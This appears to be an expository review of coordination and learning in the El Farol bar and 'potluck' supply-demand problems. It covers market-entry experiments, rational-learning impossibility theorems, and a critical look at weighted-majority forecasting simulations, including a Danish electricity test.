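Duffy and Hopkins suspected that earlier experiments had not given people enough time. Rapoport and his co-authors had run sessions of 100 rounds but kept changing the capacity, which also changed who should enter. In another 1998 experiment, Erev and Rapoport held the capacity constant for groups of 12 but ran only 20 rounds. As the session went on, their players switched less often between entering and staying out, which suggested they might eventually settle down.

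Duffy and Hopkins had groups of six play the same game for 100 rounds. Staying out paid $8. Entering paid $8.20 each if two players entered, but $6.20 each if three did. In a pure equilibrium, two players always enter and the other four never do. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each player enters with a probability of 0.22, so the number of entrants averages 1.32 with a standard deviation of about 1.

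There were nine sessions, three for each level of information. The table shows the number of entrants in the last ten rounds of each session.

| What players saw after each round | Mean entrants | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff only | 1.1, 1.9, 2.3 | 0.83, 0.54, 0.46 |
| Total entrants and payoffs | 2.1, 2.3, 3.0 | 0.83, 0.46, 1.10 |
| Everyone's individual choice | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | 0, 0, 0.63 |

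Of the three groups that saw individual choices, one sorted itself perfectly from round 54 until the end, another did so from round 85, and the third did so for only seven rounds. Groups that saw only their own payoffs moved toward sorting late in the session, although these players did not know they were in a game with other people.

The middle row is closest to the potluck, whose guests also see only totals. In the second half of these sessions, two players in each group almost never entered. Of the other 12 players, one entered every time and 11 were still switching between entering and staying out. More people entered than any equilibrium predicts. These players knew the total and the payoff rule, but they sorted themselves into entrants and non-entrants no better than players who knew only their own payoffs. With three groups of six in each condition, the ranking is tentative, but it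 gives little reason to expect potluck guests to work out quickly who should cook.

After a round with at most one entrant, though, players who could see the total entered only 30 to 40 percent of the time. In a group of six, that means about two entrants, which is the right number. Enumula and Rao's model, in which all guests respond to a shortage in the same way, describes these players poorly.

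Standard learning models cannot explain why seeing individual choices helped so much, since the total already determines the payoffs. Players may have been establishing themselves as regular entrants so that others would give way. In one group, three players competed for the two places, and at one point their average payoff fell to $6.20 a round. One of them eventually gave up, and the group was sorted from then on. This was the only clear case in the nine sessions.

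The group would have earned the most if players had taken turns, with only one entering each round, but Duffy and Hopkins saw no sign of this and say that earlier experiments had not found it either. In all nine sessions, the average payoff over 100 rounds was below the $8 that players could have earned by never entering.

### Why learning leads to sorting

Whitehead explains the theory with urns. Each person has an urn of green and red balls and draws a ball every week, going to the bar if it is green and staying at home if it is red. The person then puts the ball back and adds more of the same color, in proportion to how good the evening was. This is a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which people repeat what has worked and need to know only their own payoffs.

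Duffy and Hopkins proved that such learners end up in a pure equilibrium when payoffs fall steadily with the number of entrants. Whitehead extends the result to the bar, where the payoff drops suddenly at capacity. With probability one, the population eventually splits into people who always go and people who almost never do.

The proof uses the fact that a player's payoff at the bar depends only on how many others go. Such a game has a single quantity, called a potential, that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes action. Learning raises the potential on average, so play cannot cycle forever and must settle. It cannot settle where people are still randomizing, because small differences between them grow. If one person goes slightly more often, the bar becomes worse for the others, so they go less, which makes going even better for the first person.

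The theorem doesn't cover how long this takes. As the urns fill up, each new ball matters less, so learning slows down. Before their experiment, Duffy and Hopkins simulated several learning models, and the results suggested that 150 rounds would not look very different from 100, which is almost two years of weekly dinners.

The result may well carry over to a potluck in which all guests share the same payoff, because that payoff is a potential function. But learning would probably be even slower. A guest's own dish changes the gap by one, while the other 99 guests' choices make it vary by about five from week to week, so a good or bad dinner is very weak evidence of whether that guest was right to cook.

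Sorting has another weakness when demand varies. If 60 guests always cook and demand rises to 70, ten more have to start, and nothing determines which ten. The group could match any demand it knew in advance if each guest had a personal cutoff, with one cooking whenever demand is at least one dish, another whenever it is at least two, and so on up to 100. Players in the market-entry experiments usually knew the capacity before they chose, so the results show how people divide up a known task, but are much weaker evidence of how they would cope with a demand they had to predict.

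### When people think they are better than average

In most of these games, it does not matter who enters. Camerer and Lovallo (1999) had people decide whether to enter a contest whose outcome depended on either skill or chance. Too many entered when the outcome depended on skill, especially among participants who had volunteered knowing that skill would matter. The usual explanation is that people overrate themselves relative to their competitors.

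But in later experiments, including those by Moore and Cain (2007), people crowded into contests based on easy tasks and tended to avoid those based on hard ones, apparently because they noticed how difficult a task was for themselves and forgot that it was just as difficult for everyone else.

This kind of error does more harm than random choice because it pushes everyone in the same direction, so it does not average out in a large group. At a potluck where guests each want their own dish to be the one people eat, the error could lead to too many brownies and no soufflé.

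## Can rational agents learn to forecast one another?

Potluck guests have to forecast demand, and Enumula and Rao argue that rational guests can never do this well enough to balance the dinner. Their argument has six steps:

1. A rational agent plays only best replies to its beliefs.
2. A rational agent believes that demand this week will equal demand last week.
3. An agent predicts well if its forecast is always within some small amount ε of actual demand.
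4. So if rational agents predict well, demand never changes by more than ε from one week to the next.
5. Demand can change by more than that.
6. So rational agents do not predict well, and a group of them cannot reach balance.

Step 2 does not follow from step 1, because playing best replies restricts how an agent acts on a belief, not how it forms one. For example, a guest who expects bigger appetites in December and cooks accordingly is also playing a best reply. Step 2 also differs from Cournot's assumption, which was about rivals rather than demand.

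The argument therefore shows only that the naive forecast fails when demand varies. If demand alternates between 90 and 110 portions, the naive forecast is wrong by 20 every week, while a guest who notices the pattern is never wrong. If demand varies independently around a stable average, the best forecast is that average. Its errors have half the variance of the naive forecast's, but it will still miss by more than a small ε in some weeks. By the standard in step 3, nobody predicts such demand well, including agents who use the weighted-majority algorithm that Enumula and Rao recommend instead.

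Step 6 has a separate problem. Enumula and Rao present the impossibility argument as a formal account of oscillations in supply, but it cannot explain the swings in their all-or-nothing example. Demand never changes in that example, so the naive forecast of demand is always exactly right, and supply swings because suppliers over-correct.

Appetites in their model also do not depend on what anyone forecasts or brings, so better data or a better method can help predict them.

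### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Attendance at the El Farol bar depends on the choices of the people trying to forecast it, so if they all believe the same forecast, either everyone goes or no one does. Even a forecast of exactly 60 is wrong if people regard a bar with 60 customers as comfortable, because they all go. Arthur (1994) concludes in *Inductive Reasoning, Bounded Rationality and the Bar Problem* that people's expectations are forced to differ.

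This depends on everyone having the same sharp threshold. Suppose instead that people differ in how much crowding they tolerate, so that 100 − 2F/3 of them go when the forecast is F. A forecast of 60 then brings exactly 60 people. So a public forecast can come true even when people react to it, as long as they don't all react at the same point.

A forecast can also be a probability. Amy Greenwald, Bhubaneswar Mishra and Rohit Parikh presented an argument covering this case in 1998, and Greenwald developed it in *Learning to Play Network Games* (1999). Going to an uncrowded bar is worth 1/2, going to a crowded one −1/2, and staying at home 0. If everyone learns that the probability of an uncrowded bar is below 1/2, the forecast is wrong, because everyone stays at home and the bar is certain to be uncrowded. The forecast is also wrong if everyone learns that the probability is above 1/2, because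 everyone then goes and the bar is certain to be crowded.

That leaves p = 1/2, where people are indifferent between going and staying home. If each of them goes with a probability of about 0.605, the bar is uncrowded half the time, so the forecast is right. Everyone is also playing a best reply, which makes this the symmetric mixed equilibrium. The question is whether people can learn this forecast.

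Greenwald argues that rational agents cannot learn to forecast one another, outside a finite number of special cases. If players are rational, meaning they play best replies to their beliefs, and predictive, meaning their beliefs come to match the true probabilities, play does not converge to a Nash equilibrium of the bar game. The mixed equilibrium is hard to reach because a forecast close to 1/2 is not enough: everyone stays at home at 0.499 and everyone goes at 0.501. Even at exactly 1/2, players have no reason to go with probability 0.605 rather than any other.

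The argument depends on everyone having the same belief about whether the bar will be crowded if they go. This rules out the pure equilibria, in which the 60 regulars expect a comfortable bar and each of the other 40 expects that going would make it crowded.

Farago, Greenwald and Hall, in *Fair and Efficient Solutions to the Santa Fe Bar Problem*, simulated a way to get there. They used fictitious play, in which agents expect the future to match the frequencies they have seen so far and play a best reply. If every agent tracks how often the bar has been uncrowded, they all share one belief, and attendance oscillates. If each agent counts only the nights on which it went itself, beliefs diverge. Attendance then settled at exactly 60, with every agent going always or never. These agents still maximize their payoffs given their beliefs, so they are rational in Greenwald's sense. (Agents that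 start out identical must first come to act differently, which presumably depends on how they break ties.)

### When Bayesian players come to predict each other

The most important positive result on rational learning is in Kalai and Lehrer's *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993). Each player starts with beliefs about the others' strategies for the whole repeated game and updates them by Bayes' rule. Players know their own payoffs and choose the best strategy given their beliefs. If their initial beliefs are compatible with the others' actual strategies, players eventually predict future play accurately, and play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

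Rational players can learn to forecast one another if each gives the others' true strategies some positive probability, however small. This is called the "grain of truth" condition. Suppose a guest thinks there is a 1 percent chance that her neighbor always brings a dish and a 99 percent chance that he tosses a coin every week to decide. After he has brought a dish ten weeks in a row, she should be 91 percent sure that he always does. If he is tossing a coin, she can learn the probability that he brings a dish, but she can't predict whether he will bring one in a given week.

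Nachbar points out in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1996; published in *Econometrica* in 1997) that no forecasting rule works against every opponent. If a rule gives the probability that a neighbor will bring a dish, the neighbor can make it wrong by at least 1/2 every week by bringing one when, and only when, that probability is 1/2 or less. Players must therefore rule out some strategies in advance, and a theory of learning has to explain why their opponents' actual strategies are not among them.

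Nachbar considers players who can learn to predict any strategy in some "conventional" set, such as all strategies below a certain level of complexity. The set must be neutral, meaning roughly that it does not depend on the payoffs, treats all players and all actions alike, and includes simple variants of any strategy it contains. If it includes a strategy that randomizes, it must also include one that makes the same choices without randomizing. Nachbar proves that in any two-player game where neither player has a weakly dominant strategy (one that is never worse than the alternatives), the players' best replies cannot both belong to the set if the players are impatient enough. At least one player who expects a conventional opponent therefore does best by playing an unconventional strategy. In some games, including matching pennies, this is true however patient the players are.

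In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Suppose each player thinks the other either always shows heads, always shows tails, or tosses the coin. A player who can detect "always heads" should exploit it, and so should watch the opponent before settling on a side. But this adaptive strategy is not one of the three each player considers possible, and adding it to the list only makes the best reply more complicated.

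The same problem can arise when players want the same thing. Suppose a dinner needs one dish, and each of two guests thinks the other always brings one, never brings one, or tosses a coin to decide. In the first week both bring a dish. Each now thinks the other probably always brings one, so in the second week neither does. The two weeks together rule out "always" and "never", so each guest concludes that the other is tossing a coin. Bringing a dish and bringing nothing now look equally good, so it is rational for both to bring nothing from then on. If they do, they go hungry every week, while each still thinks there is an even chance that the other will bring a dish. Nachbar gives an equivalent example with coins. He claims only that theory cannot rule out such failures, and does not estimate how often they would happen.

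Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that Nachbar asks for more than convergence requires. Players need to be able to predict only the strategies that would be optimal to play, not every strategy in the set. Norman shows that this weaker requirement is consistent in many of the games covered by Nachbar's theorem, including an important class of coordination games. Rational players can therefore learn an equilibrium under some beliefs, even though the hungry guests show what can go wrong under others.

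### Opponents with unknown payoffs

Foster and Young reach a stronger negative conclusion in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001). They allow any beliefs, any learning rule based on observed actions, and any degree of patience short of valuing the distant future as much as the present. Prediction is harder in their setting because players don't know exactly what the others want.

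The theorem covers two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium requires both players to randomize over all their actions. Matching pennies is the simplest example. Before play begins, each payoff shifts by a small random amount. Both players know the distribution of these shifts, but each sees only their own payoffs. A player learns to predict the other if the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the true ones falls to zero, which allows occasional bad forecasts. For almost every set of payoffs, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play never settles near equilibrium.

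The reasoning is simplest for players who care only about the current round. Suppose both predict well. They cannot both be certain to choose a particular side, since the one who was going to lose would foresee this and switch. So at least one of them must be randomizing. But a rational player randomizes only when both sides have exactly the same expected payoff. If the player who wants a mismatch expects heads with probability 0.127, this requires

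0.127 u(HH) + 0.873 u(TH) = 0.127 u(HT) + 0.873 u(TT)

Here u is that player's payoff, and the opponent's choice comes first in each pair. The forecast depends only on past play, so it cannot vary with payoffs the opponent has never seen. There are countably many possible histories, and so countably many such equations, and payoffs drawn from a continuous range have zero probability of satisfying any of them. Patient players could try more elaborate strategies, but Foster and Young show that good prediction would require both players to randomize for many rounds in a row, which again requires an exact coincidence.

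This difficulty disappears in the original game with known payoffs of a dollar, because the players can work out the equilibrium and expect each other to toss a fair coin. Young (2008), in *Understanding Strategic Learning Through Game Theory and Agent Based Modeling*, describes the general difficulty as interactive, meaning that each player's learning complicates what everybody else has to learn.

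### Learning without accurate prediction

Players who cannot predict one another may still appear to be in equilibrium. When two people use fictitious play in matching pennies, each shows heads about half the time in the long run. Yet typically neither ever randomizes, and each comes to believe that the other is tossing a coin, although the other's next move is already determined. Attendance at a bar could similarly average 60 without anybody forecasting well. In some larger games, as Nachbar notes, even the averages under fictitious play don't match equilibrium. Play can follow cycles that are obvious to an outsider but that the players never notice.

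Other learning rules make no predictions. One family uses regret, the payoff a player would have gained by choosing differently in the past. At the bar, a person adds up how much better off they would have been at home on the nights they went and, separately, how much better off they would have been at the bar on the nights they stayed home. In the two-action version Greenwald describes, the player chooses each action with a probability proportional to the regret for not having chosen it. Someone whose regret is 30 for having gone and 10 for having stayed home goes next time with a probability of 1/4.

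If everybody uses such a rule, the long-run pattern of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. This is a weaker result than convergence to Nash equilibrium, because the set includes every Nash equilibrium as well as arrangements such as the host's posted list. In Farago and colleagues' simulation of a related rule, average attendance was 60.04. They give the variance as 5.11, but this is probably the standard deviation, which would be close to the random benchmark of 4.9.

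Even a successful rule of this kind need not make people better off. Farago and colleagues value an uncrowded visit at 1 and a crowded one at −1. If each of the 100 people goes with a probability of 0.6, close to the mixed equilibrium, their total expected payoff is about 0.5, so the group could learn the equilibrium perfectly and gain almost nothing from having a bar. If each went with a probability of 0.5, the total would be 47.8.

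Another approach is to drop the assumption of perfect rationality. Foster and Young (1996), in *Learning with Hazy Beliefs*, had found that rational players who predict well and learn deterministically fail to converge in many games. In *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*, each player holds a hypothesis about the others' strategies, tests it against their recent actions, and replaces it if it fails the test. Players reply only nearly optimally, so they can randomize when two actions have almost the same payoff, and the exact coincidence in the 2001 theorem is no longer necessary. Such players are close to equilibrium nearly all the time.

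Learning does not settle in every game, though. *Unlearnable Games and "Satisficing" Decisions* (2023) studies many agents who repeatedly choose between two actions. A fixed matrix determines how each agent's choice affects the others. In general, the agents' behavior never settles, even though nothing changes for each agent except the other agents' behavior. It can settle only if their effects on each other are highly reciprocal, and even then the outcome is far from the best possible. Some noise in the learning rule raised the average payoff in the most favorable case. At a bar or a potluck, everyone affects everyone else in the same way through the total, so those interactions are probably closer to the reciprocal case.

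### Beliefs that include their own best replies

In 2016, Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein addressed the grain-of-truth condition in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* by constructing a set of strategies. The set contains every strategy a computer program can carry out, along with best replies to beliefs about which strategies in the set opponents will use. A Bayesian player who gives some probability to every strategy in the set therefore allows for opponents who reason the same way.

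The construction uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that a program can query to find out whether another program will produce a given output with more than a certain probability, even if that other program also queries the oracle. When the true probability is exactly at the threshold, the oracle may answer at random. This avoids the usual contradiction, in which a program looks up its own predicted output and then produces the opposite. By Nachbar's theorem, the set of strategies cannot satisfy all his neutrality conditions. It seems to violate the one about randomizing, since some of its strategies depend on the oracle's random answers and have no counterpart without them.

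Cole Wyeth and co-authors extended the work in 2025. Their set contains the best replies to every reasonable prior belief over it. If the players know the repeated game, they converge as in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. For players who don't know the game, both papers use Thompson sampling, in which a player picks one hypothesis at random in proportion to its current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. Players who do this eventually play approximate equilibria.

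The reflective oracle construction shows that rational players can hold consistent beliefs about one another, but it isn't a practical forecasting method. No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, although a program can approximate one more and more closely. The result also doesn't contradict Foster and Young, because their players fall outside the construction. A payoff drawn at random from a continuous range is almost certainly a number that no program can compute, even with the oracle's help.

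### Which impossibility applies to the potluck?

None of these theorems shows that rational guests must fail at the potluck where food is divisible and everyone knows the size of the group. Guests who divide a shared demand forecast equally, and expect the others to do the same, predict one another perfectly. Enumula and Rao's impossibility result applies here only to guests who insist on the naive forecast when demand varies.

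If guests don't know how many others there are, they have to learn what the rest will bring. As long as they all want the dinner to balance, this is the kind of coordination problem in which Norman finds that rational learning can work. Success is possible but not guaranteed, as it was for the two hungry guests.

With whole dishes, or at the bar, Greenwald's result applies to people who share the same belief, so it does not rule out people with different beliefs sorting themselves into regulars and stay-at-homes. Foster and Young's main theorem does not apply, because it requires every equilibrium to involve randomizing, and an equilibrium with 60 regulars involves none. Anyone who switched in that equilibrium would lose a fixed amount, so a little uncertainty about payoffs would not disturb it. Foster and Young extend the theorem to any finite game with normally distributed payoff changes,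 but the extension shows only that there is some chance of failure. That chance arises because normal changes are occasionally large enough to turn any game into something like matching pennies, and it could be tiny.

Their main theorem does apply to a bar with two customers, one of whom wants company while the other wants to be alone. Greenwald points out that this game is matching pennies. A potluck would be as unpredictable only if some guests were trying to keep supply from matching demand.

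## How much does combining several forecasts help?

Enumula and Rao propose replacing the naive forecast with a weighted average of several forecasts, in which the more accurate predictors gain weight over time. The method comes from machine learning and goes by the name of the weighted-majority algorithm. (They call it "non-rational" only because they reserve "rational" for the naive forecast.)

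Each guest starts by drawing a few predictors at random from a common pool. Enumula and Rao suggest five kinds:

- the average demand over the last ten or so dinners
- the demand at one of those dinners, picked at random
- the demand at the last dinner, which is the naive forecast
- an "oracle", which provides a forecast from outside information
- a function of time, which could for example expect more electricity use by day than at night

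Before each dinner, the guest multiplies each prediction by its weight, adds up the results and divides by the sum of the weights. Afterwards, the guest compares each prediction with actual demand and multiplies its weight by

β^v

Here β is a fixed number between 0 and 1, and v is the larger of prediction/demand and demand/prediction. A perfect prediction has v = 1, and worse ones have a higher v and lose more weight. Finally, the guest divides all the weights by their sum so that they add up to one again. This normalization doesn't change the forecast but stops the weights from shrinking toward zero, since even a perfect predictor's weight is multiplied by β every week.

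Suppose a guest has two predictors with equal weights, and β is 0.5. The predictors forecast 90 and 120 portions, so the guest forecasts 105, and demand turns out to be 100. The low prediction has v = 100/90, or 1.11, and the high one has v = 120/100, or 1.2. The update multiplies the predictors' weights by 0.463 and 0.435, and normalizing gives about 0.515 and 0.485. If the predictors made the same two predictions again, the guest would forecast 104.5 instead of 105.

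If these numbers repeated every week, the forecast would fall to 100 after about 11 weeks, which is exactly right. But it would then keep falling, reaching 93 after 36 weeks and eventually approaching 90. The method moves toward the best single predictor, even when a blend would be better. (Here the ideal would be to keep two thirds of the weight on the low prediction and one third on the high one.)

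The penalty is also larger for a prediction that is too low than for one that is too high by the same amount. When demand is 100, a prediction of 50 has v = 2, while a prediction of 150 has v = 1.5. Predictors that run high therefore keep more weight, which should tilt the group slightly toward excess. Enumula and Rao don't discuss this.

### What the guarantee covers

The method has a good theoretical pedigree. Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, proved that the combined forecast does almost as well as the best predictor in the pool, although the forecaster doesn't know in advance which one that is. Their basic algorithm handles yes-or-no predictions, but one version handles numbers between 0 and 1, which would suit demand measured as a fraction of its maximum. This version bases the penalty on the absolute error, not on a ratio. If there are n predictors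 with equal starting weights, and the best of them has a total error of m over some run of weeks, the total error of the combined forecast is at most

[ln n + m ln(1/β)] / (1 − β)

The proof compares the pool's total weight with the weight of its best predictor. Every error in the combined forecast reduces the total weight by at least a certain proportion. But the total can never fall below the best predictor's weight, which shrinks slowly because that predictor makes small errors. So the combined forecast can't make large errors for long unless the best predictor does too.

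With five predictors and β = 0.9, the limit is about 16.1 + 1.05m. If the best predictor misses by an average of 5 percent of maximum demand over 1,000 dinners, m is 50, and the combined forecast misses by at most 6.9 percent on average. The same proof works for Enumula and Rao's penalty, with v − 1 as the measure of error, as long as no prediction is more than double or less than half the actual demand.

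The guarantee makes no assumptions about how demand behaves, so it holds for seasonal demand, random demand, or demand chosen by an opponent. But it compares the combined forecast only with the best single predictor over the whole run, which may not be good enough if conditions change. Suppose one predictor has been ahead for 100 weeks by as much as in the example above. Its weight is now almost 500 times the other's, and if the other predictor then leads by the same margin, the weights take another 100 weeks to become equal again. For yes-or-no predictions, Littlestone and Warmuth give a variant that recovers faster because it stops reducing any weight that falls below a small share of the total. Enumula and Rao's version does not include this rule.

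More importantly for the potluck, the guarantee covers one person's forecasting error, not the total supply. That person's forecast can be as good as promised while the dinner has too much or too little food. The El Farol bar is the clearest example. If all 100 people use the method with the same predictors, they share one forecast of attendance and either all go or all stay home, so the forecast is wrong by at least 40 people every week. The guarantee still holds, but only because every predictor must then be doing nearly as badly.

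A good predictor of demand can exist in the potluck game, but the algorithm has no rule for turning forecasts into contributions. Radziszewska and colleagues conclude from their simulations that suppliers gain more from knowing what other producers will do than from better data on past consumption. This is plausible, but they did not simulate suppliers who had this knowledge.

### What the simulation shows

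In Enumula and Rao's 1,000 simulated dinners, mean demand was 48,200 units, and weighting the forecasts raised mean supply from 47,580 to 48,284. The size of the mismatch between supply and demand is more informative. It was 22.6 percent smaller on average with weighting than with the naive forecast, and 41.5 percent smaller in the best case. Weighting did better than the naive forecast about 99.5 percent of the time.

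The agents could have achieved a similar improvement by taking a simple average of past demand, without learning to coordinate. The following calculation is not from Enumula and Rao. Suppose demand is independent from week to week with variance σ², and each agent brings a fixed share of the total demand it forecasts. With the naive forecast, the gap is the difference between two independent weeks of demand, so its variance is 2σ². An average of the last ten weeks has a variance of only σ²/10, so using it as the forecast reduces the variance of the gap to 1.1σ². The typical gap is then √(1.1/2) ≈ 0.74 times as large, a reduction of 26 percent. Agents using this average don't weight anything, learn which predictor works, or take account of one another.

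A fixed mixture comes even closer to the published figure. Suppose every agent always gives equal weight to the ten-week average, a random recent week and the naive forecast. With 100 agents, the random picks average out to nearly the ten-week average. The variance of the gap is then about 1.2σ², and the typical gap is 22.5 percent smaller than with the naive forecast.

The match with 22.6 percent may well be a coincidence, because the simulated agents cannot have brought fixed shares of the naive forecast. If they had, total supply over the 1,000 dinners would have been the same series as demand, shifted by one week. Average supply and average demand could then have differed by at most 100 units, since total demand never exceeded 100,000. The actual difference was 620. Something else was holding supply down, perhaps the rule for deciding contributions, and weighting may have reduced that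 problem too. The calculation therefore shows that a gain of this size is not evidence of coordination, although it doesn't rule coordination out.

Enumula and Rao say they used all five kinds of predictor, including the oracle, which "gives consumption". If its forecasts contained information about the coming week's demand, the weighted agents had information that the naive agents lacked. The oracle was probably not perfect, since agents who held a perfect one should have learned to rely on it, and the gain should then have been much larger. But even a mediocre oracle would make the comparison unfair. The paper does not report the oracle's accuracy, the value of β, or the number of predictors each agent drew.

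It is also unclear whether "99.5 percent of the time" refers to single dinners or to runs of dinners. If demand is independent and normally distributed, a ten-week average beats the naive forecast in only about 64 percent of individual weeks, because the naive forecast is sometimes closer by luck. But over runs of 100 weeks, the average would almost always be more accurate. The largest reduction, 41.5 percent, also suggests that each comparison covered several dinners, since at a single dinner weighting could, by luck, cut the gap by nearly 100 percent.

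Weighting is still useful because agents needn't know how demand behaves. If demand in successive weeks has a correlation of r, the naive forecast has an error variance of 2(1 − r)σ², while always forecasting the long-run average gives σ². The naive forecast is therefore better when r is above 0.5, and at r = 0.9 its typical error is less than half as large. An agent who doesn't know r can include both predictors and use the weights to favor the more accurate one. If demand is independent from week to week, however, even knowing the true long-run average would reduce the naive forecaster's typical error by only 29 percent.

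### A test on Danish electricity data

Ngondya (2018), in *Demand-side management framework for deregulated electricity markets*, applied the method to hourly data from the Danish electricity market for March to June 2016, simulating four competing utilities for 25 days. For each hour of the day, the utilities had six predictors based on demand in that hour on the previous ten days: the average, the value on a random day, the previous day's value, the highest value, the lowest value, and the midpoint between the highest and lowest. Each utility drew four predictors at random every time and combined them with β = 0.996.

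From about the twelfth day, the four utilities arrived at roughly the same figure for a given hour. Ngondya calls this figure "optimal demand" and reports that it varied less than actual demand. At 7 a.m., for instance, the peak-to-average ratio was 1.26 for actual demand and 1.06 for optimal demand. He concludes that the algorithm can make demand and supply less variable.

But the algorithm took actual demand as given from the historical record, and the tables list the same figures for all four utilities. "Optimal demand" is the combined forecast, and nothing in the simulation made consumers use that amount. A forecast that averages several past days will nearly always be smoother than the days themselves. If the utilities had generated this smoother amount while consumers' demand stayed the same, the difference would have been excess or starvation.

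That difference was often large. Ngondya's mean errors ranged from 5 to 33 percent. At 9 a.m. actual demand was 2,117.5, and the four forecasts lay between 2,762 and 2,824. If each utility had supplied a quarter of its forecast, the market would have had an excess of 32 percent. The first utility's forecasts were too high in 19 of the 24 hours and about 11 percent too high over the whole day. Agreement among the four forecasts was not evidence that they were accurate. Although the utilities drew different predictors, all the predictors used the same ten days, so the utilities' errors were highly correlated and did not cancel out.

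Ngondya acknowledges that some errors are significant but argues that the reduction in variation is what matters. This makes more sense given his larger plan, in which utilities would use the forecasts to limit how much power customers can draw, and a separate algorithm would shift appliance use to fit within those limits. Demand would then adjust to the forecast. However, any balance between supply and demand would come from the limits and the scheduling, and the Danish test included neither.

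The test is also weak evidence about learning, because β was so close to 1. If one predictor's error was 30 percentage points larger than another's every day, their weights would differ by only about 3 percent after 25 days. Ngondya reports that all the weights started at 1 and ended close to 0.9, and he attributes the fall to prediction errors. But without normalization, even a predictor that was exactly right every day would have ended at 0.996²⁵, which is also about 0.90. The utilities were in effect taking a plain average of whichever four predictors they had drawn. Ngondya also found that the system diverged when β was below 0.9, which is odd, since a weighted average cannot lie outside the range of the predictions it combines.

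Littlestone and Warmuth's guarantee doesn't help over a run as short as 25 days. With four predictors and β = 0.996, its upper bound on the total error is at least 347, but the total error over 25 days can't exceed 25.

Ngondya compared the method only with a version in which individual consumers acted as the potluck agents, not with the naive forecast or any single predictor. That version's errors ranged from 10.4 to 57.9 percent, and he concludes that modeling utilities as the agents works better. But that version used a different data set, of 100,000 household profiles, so the difference may reflect the data more than the choice of agents.

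### Cargo, solar homes and servers

Researchers have applied the potluck model in several other areas, mostly to forecast demand. *Air Cargo Demand Modeling and Prediction* (Totamane, Dasgupta and Rao, 2014) treats airlines as producers that do not communicate. It predicts the demand for an airline's cargo service on a route and how full its flights will be, and uses these predictions to propose a new capacity plan.

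*Simulation and Pricing Mechanism Analysis of a Solar-Powered Electrical Microgrid* (Maity and Rao, 2010) models a small township whose homes generate solar power. The homes use this power directly when they can and otherwise draw on batteries, so unlike potluck guests, they can save some of today's excess for later.

Singh and Rao (2010), in *Modeling and reducing power consumption in large IT systems*, build predictors from patterns they look for in past use of computing resources. In their 2012 patent application with the same title, individual servers calculate the predictors and weights for the whole system. If the servers have a single owner, a central scheduler could make one forecast and assign the work, so the lack of coordination that defines the potluck would be a design choice.

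### What a fair test would compare

A better experiment would separate errors in forecasting from errors in acting on the forecasts. If each agent forecasts total demand, the gap splits into two parts:

gap = (demand − average forecast) + (average forecast − supply)

Better predictors can shrink the first part. The second part depends on how agents decide what to bring, and it is zero if each agent brings an equal share of its own forecast. Reporting both parts would show which one an improvement came from, but none of the potluck simulations described here reports both.

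All the agents would need the same rule for turning forecasts into contributions, whichever forecasting method they used. The weighted-majority method should be compared with the naive forecast, the ten-week average and a mixture with fixed equal weights. If it beat the naive forecast but not the fixed mixture, the benefit would come from averaging rather than from learning the weights. Every method should have access to the same information, so the oracle would have to be removed or its forecast made available to all of them.

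The result will depend on the pattern of demand, so the test should include independent demand, persistent demand, and demand whose pattern changes partway through. With real electricity data, the obvious forecasts to compare against are demand at the same hour yesterday and at the same hour a week ago. Ngondya suggests adding a predictor that distinguishes weekdays from weekends.

One condition should also give agents the exact demand in advance, as Croson and colleagues did in the beer game, so that any remaining gap would come from how they divide the work.

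## Does it help if agents use different forecasting rules?

If everyone deciding whether to go to the El Farol bar acts on the same forecast, either everyone goes or nobody does. In 1994, Arthur simulated what happens when their forecasts differ. He wrote several dozen predictors, copied them many times and gave each of 100 people a random set (6, 12 or 23, for example). The predictors included last week's attendance, the attendance two or five weeks ago, the average of the last four weeks, an extension of the recent trend, and a constant 67. Each week, people used whichever of their own predictors had recently been the most accurate, and went to the bar if it forecast fewer than 60 people. They then updated the accuracy records of all their predictors, including the ones they had not used.

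Average attendance always converged to 60, whatever mix of predictors Arthur assigned, and no lasting cycles appeared. If the bar had been full every third week, predictors that look three weeks back would have become accurate, and the people who had them would have stayed home on the busy nights, ending the cycle.

Arthur calls the predictors in use an "ecology" because the accuracy of each one depends on which others people are using. On average, 40 percent of them forecast more than 60 people and 60 percent forecast fewer, but people kept switching predictors. He compares this to a forest that keeps its outline while individual trees come and go. He argues that the split lasts because imbalances correct themselves. If 70 percent of the predictors in use forecast a crowd for a long time, only 30 people would go. Predictors that forecast about 30 would then become the most accurate, and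 more people would start going.

The 60/40 split follows from the average attendance, so it is not a separate finding. People go exactly when their predictor forecasts fewer than 60, so an average attendance of 60 out of 100 means that, on average, 60 percent of the predictors in use forecast below 60. The ecology adds only that the predictors in use keep changing. Arthur gives no figure for how much attendance fluctuated, and he says that making his argument mathematically exact looks difficult.

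### Rules that lean one way

Challet and colleagues point out that average attendance can match the 60 available seats without any learning. Suppose each of 100 people picks a rule at random from all the possible ways of turning past attendance into a forecast between 0 and 100. Such a rule gives a forecast below 60 about 60 percent of the time. If each person keeps the same rule forever, however badly it does, and attends whenever the forecast is below 60, about 60 people attend on average.

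Arthur chose his predictors by hand, and he says that many of them could lean toward high forecasts without changing the result. This can fail when each person has few predictors. Suppose each predictor forecasts a crowded bar 70 percent of the time, and each person has two. In any given round, both predictors forecast a crowd for about 49 of the 100 people, who therefore stay home. At most about 51 people can go, however well they choose between their predictors, so a bar with 60 seats usually has empty ones. If each person has six such predictors, all six forecast a crowd for only about 12 people, and attendance can reach 60. This may be why average attendance always settled at the right level in Arthur's model, where each person had at least six predictors.

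Correcting a lean is harder when there are many possible histories, because a person who picks a rule has to follow it after every one of them. Challet and colleagues give equations for a very large population in which each person has two rules, all histories are equally common, and the bar holds 60 percent of the people. According to these equations, learning can correct a lean of at most about 14 percentage points if people look back two weeks, and 3.5 points if they look back six. With a larger lean, average attendance stays above or below capacity.

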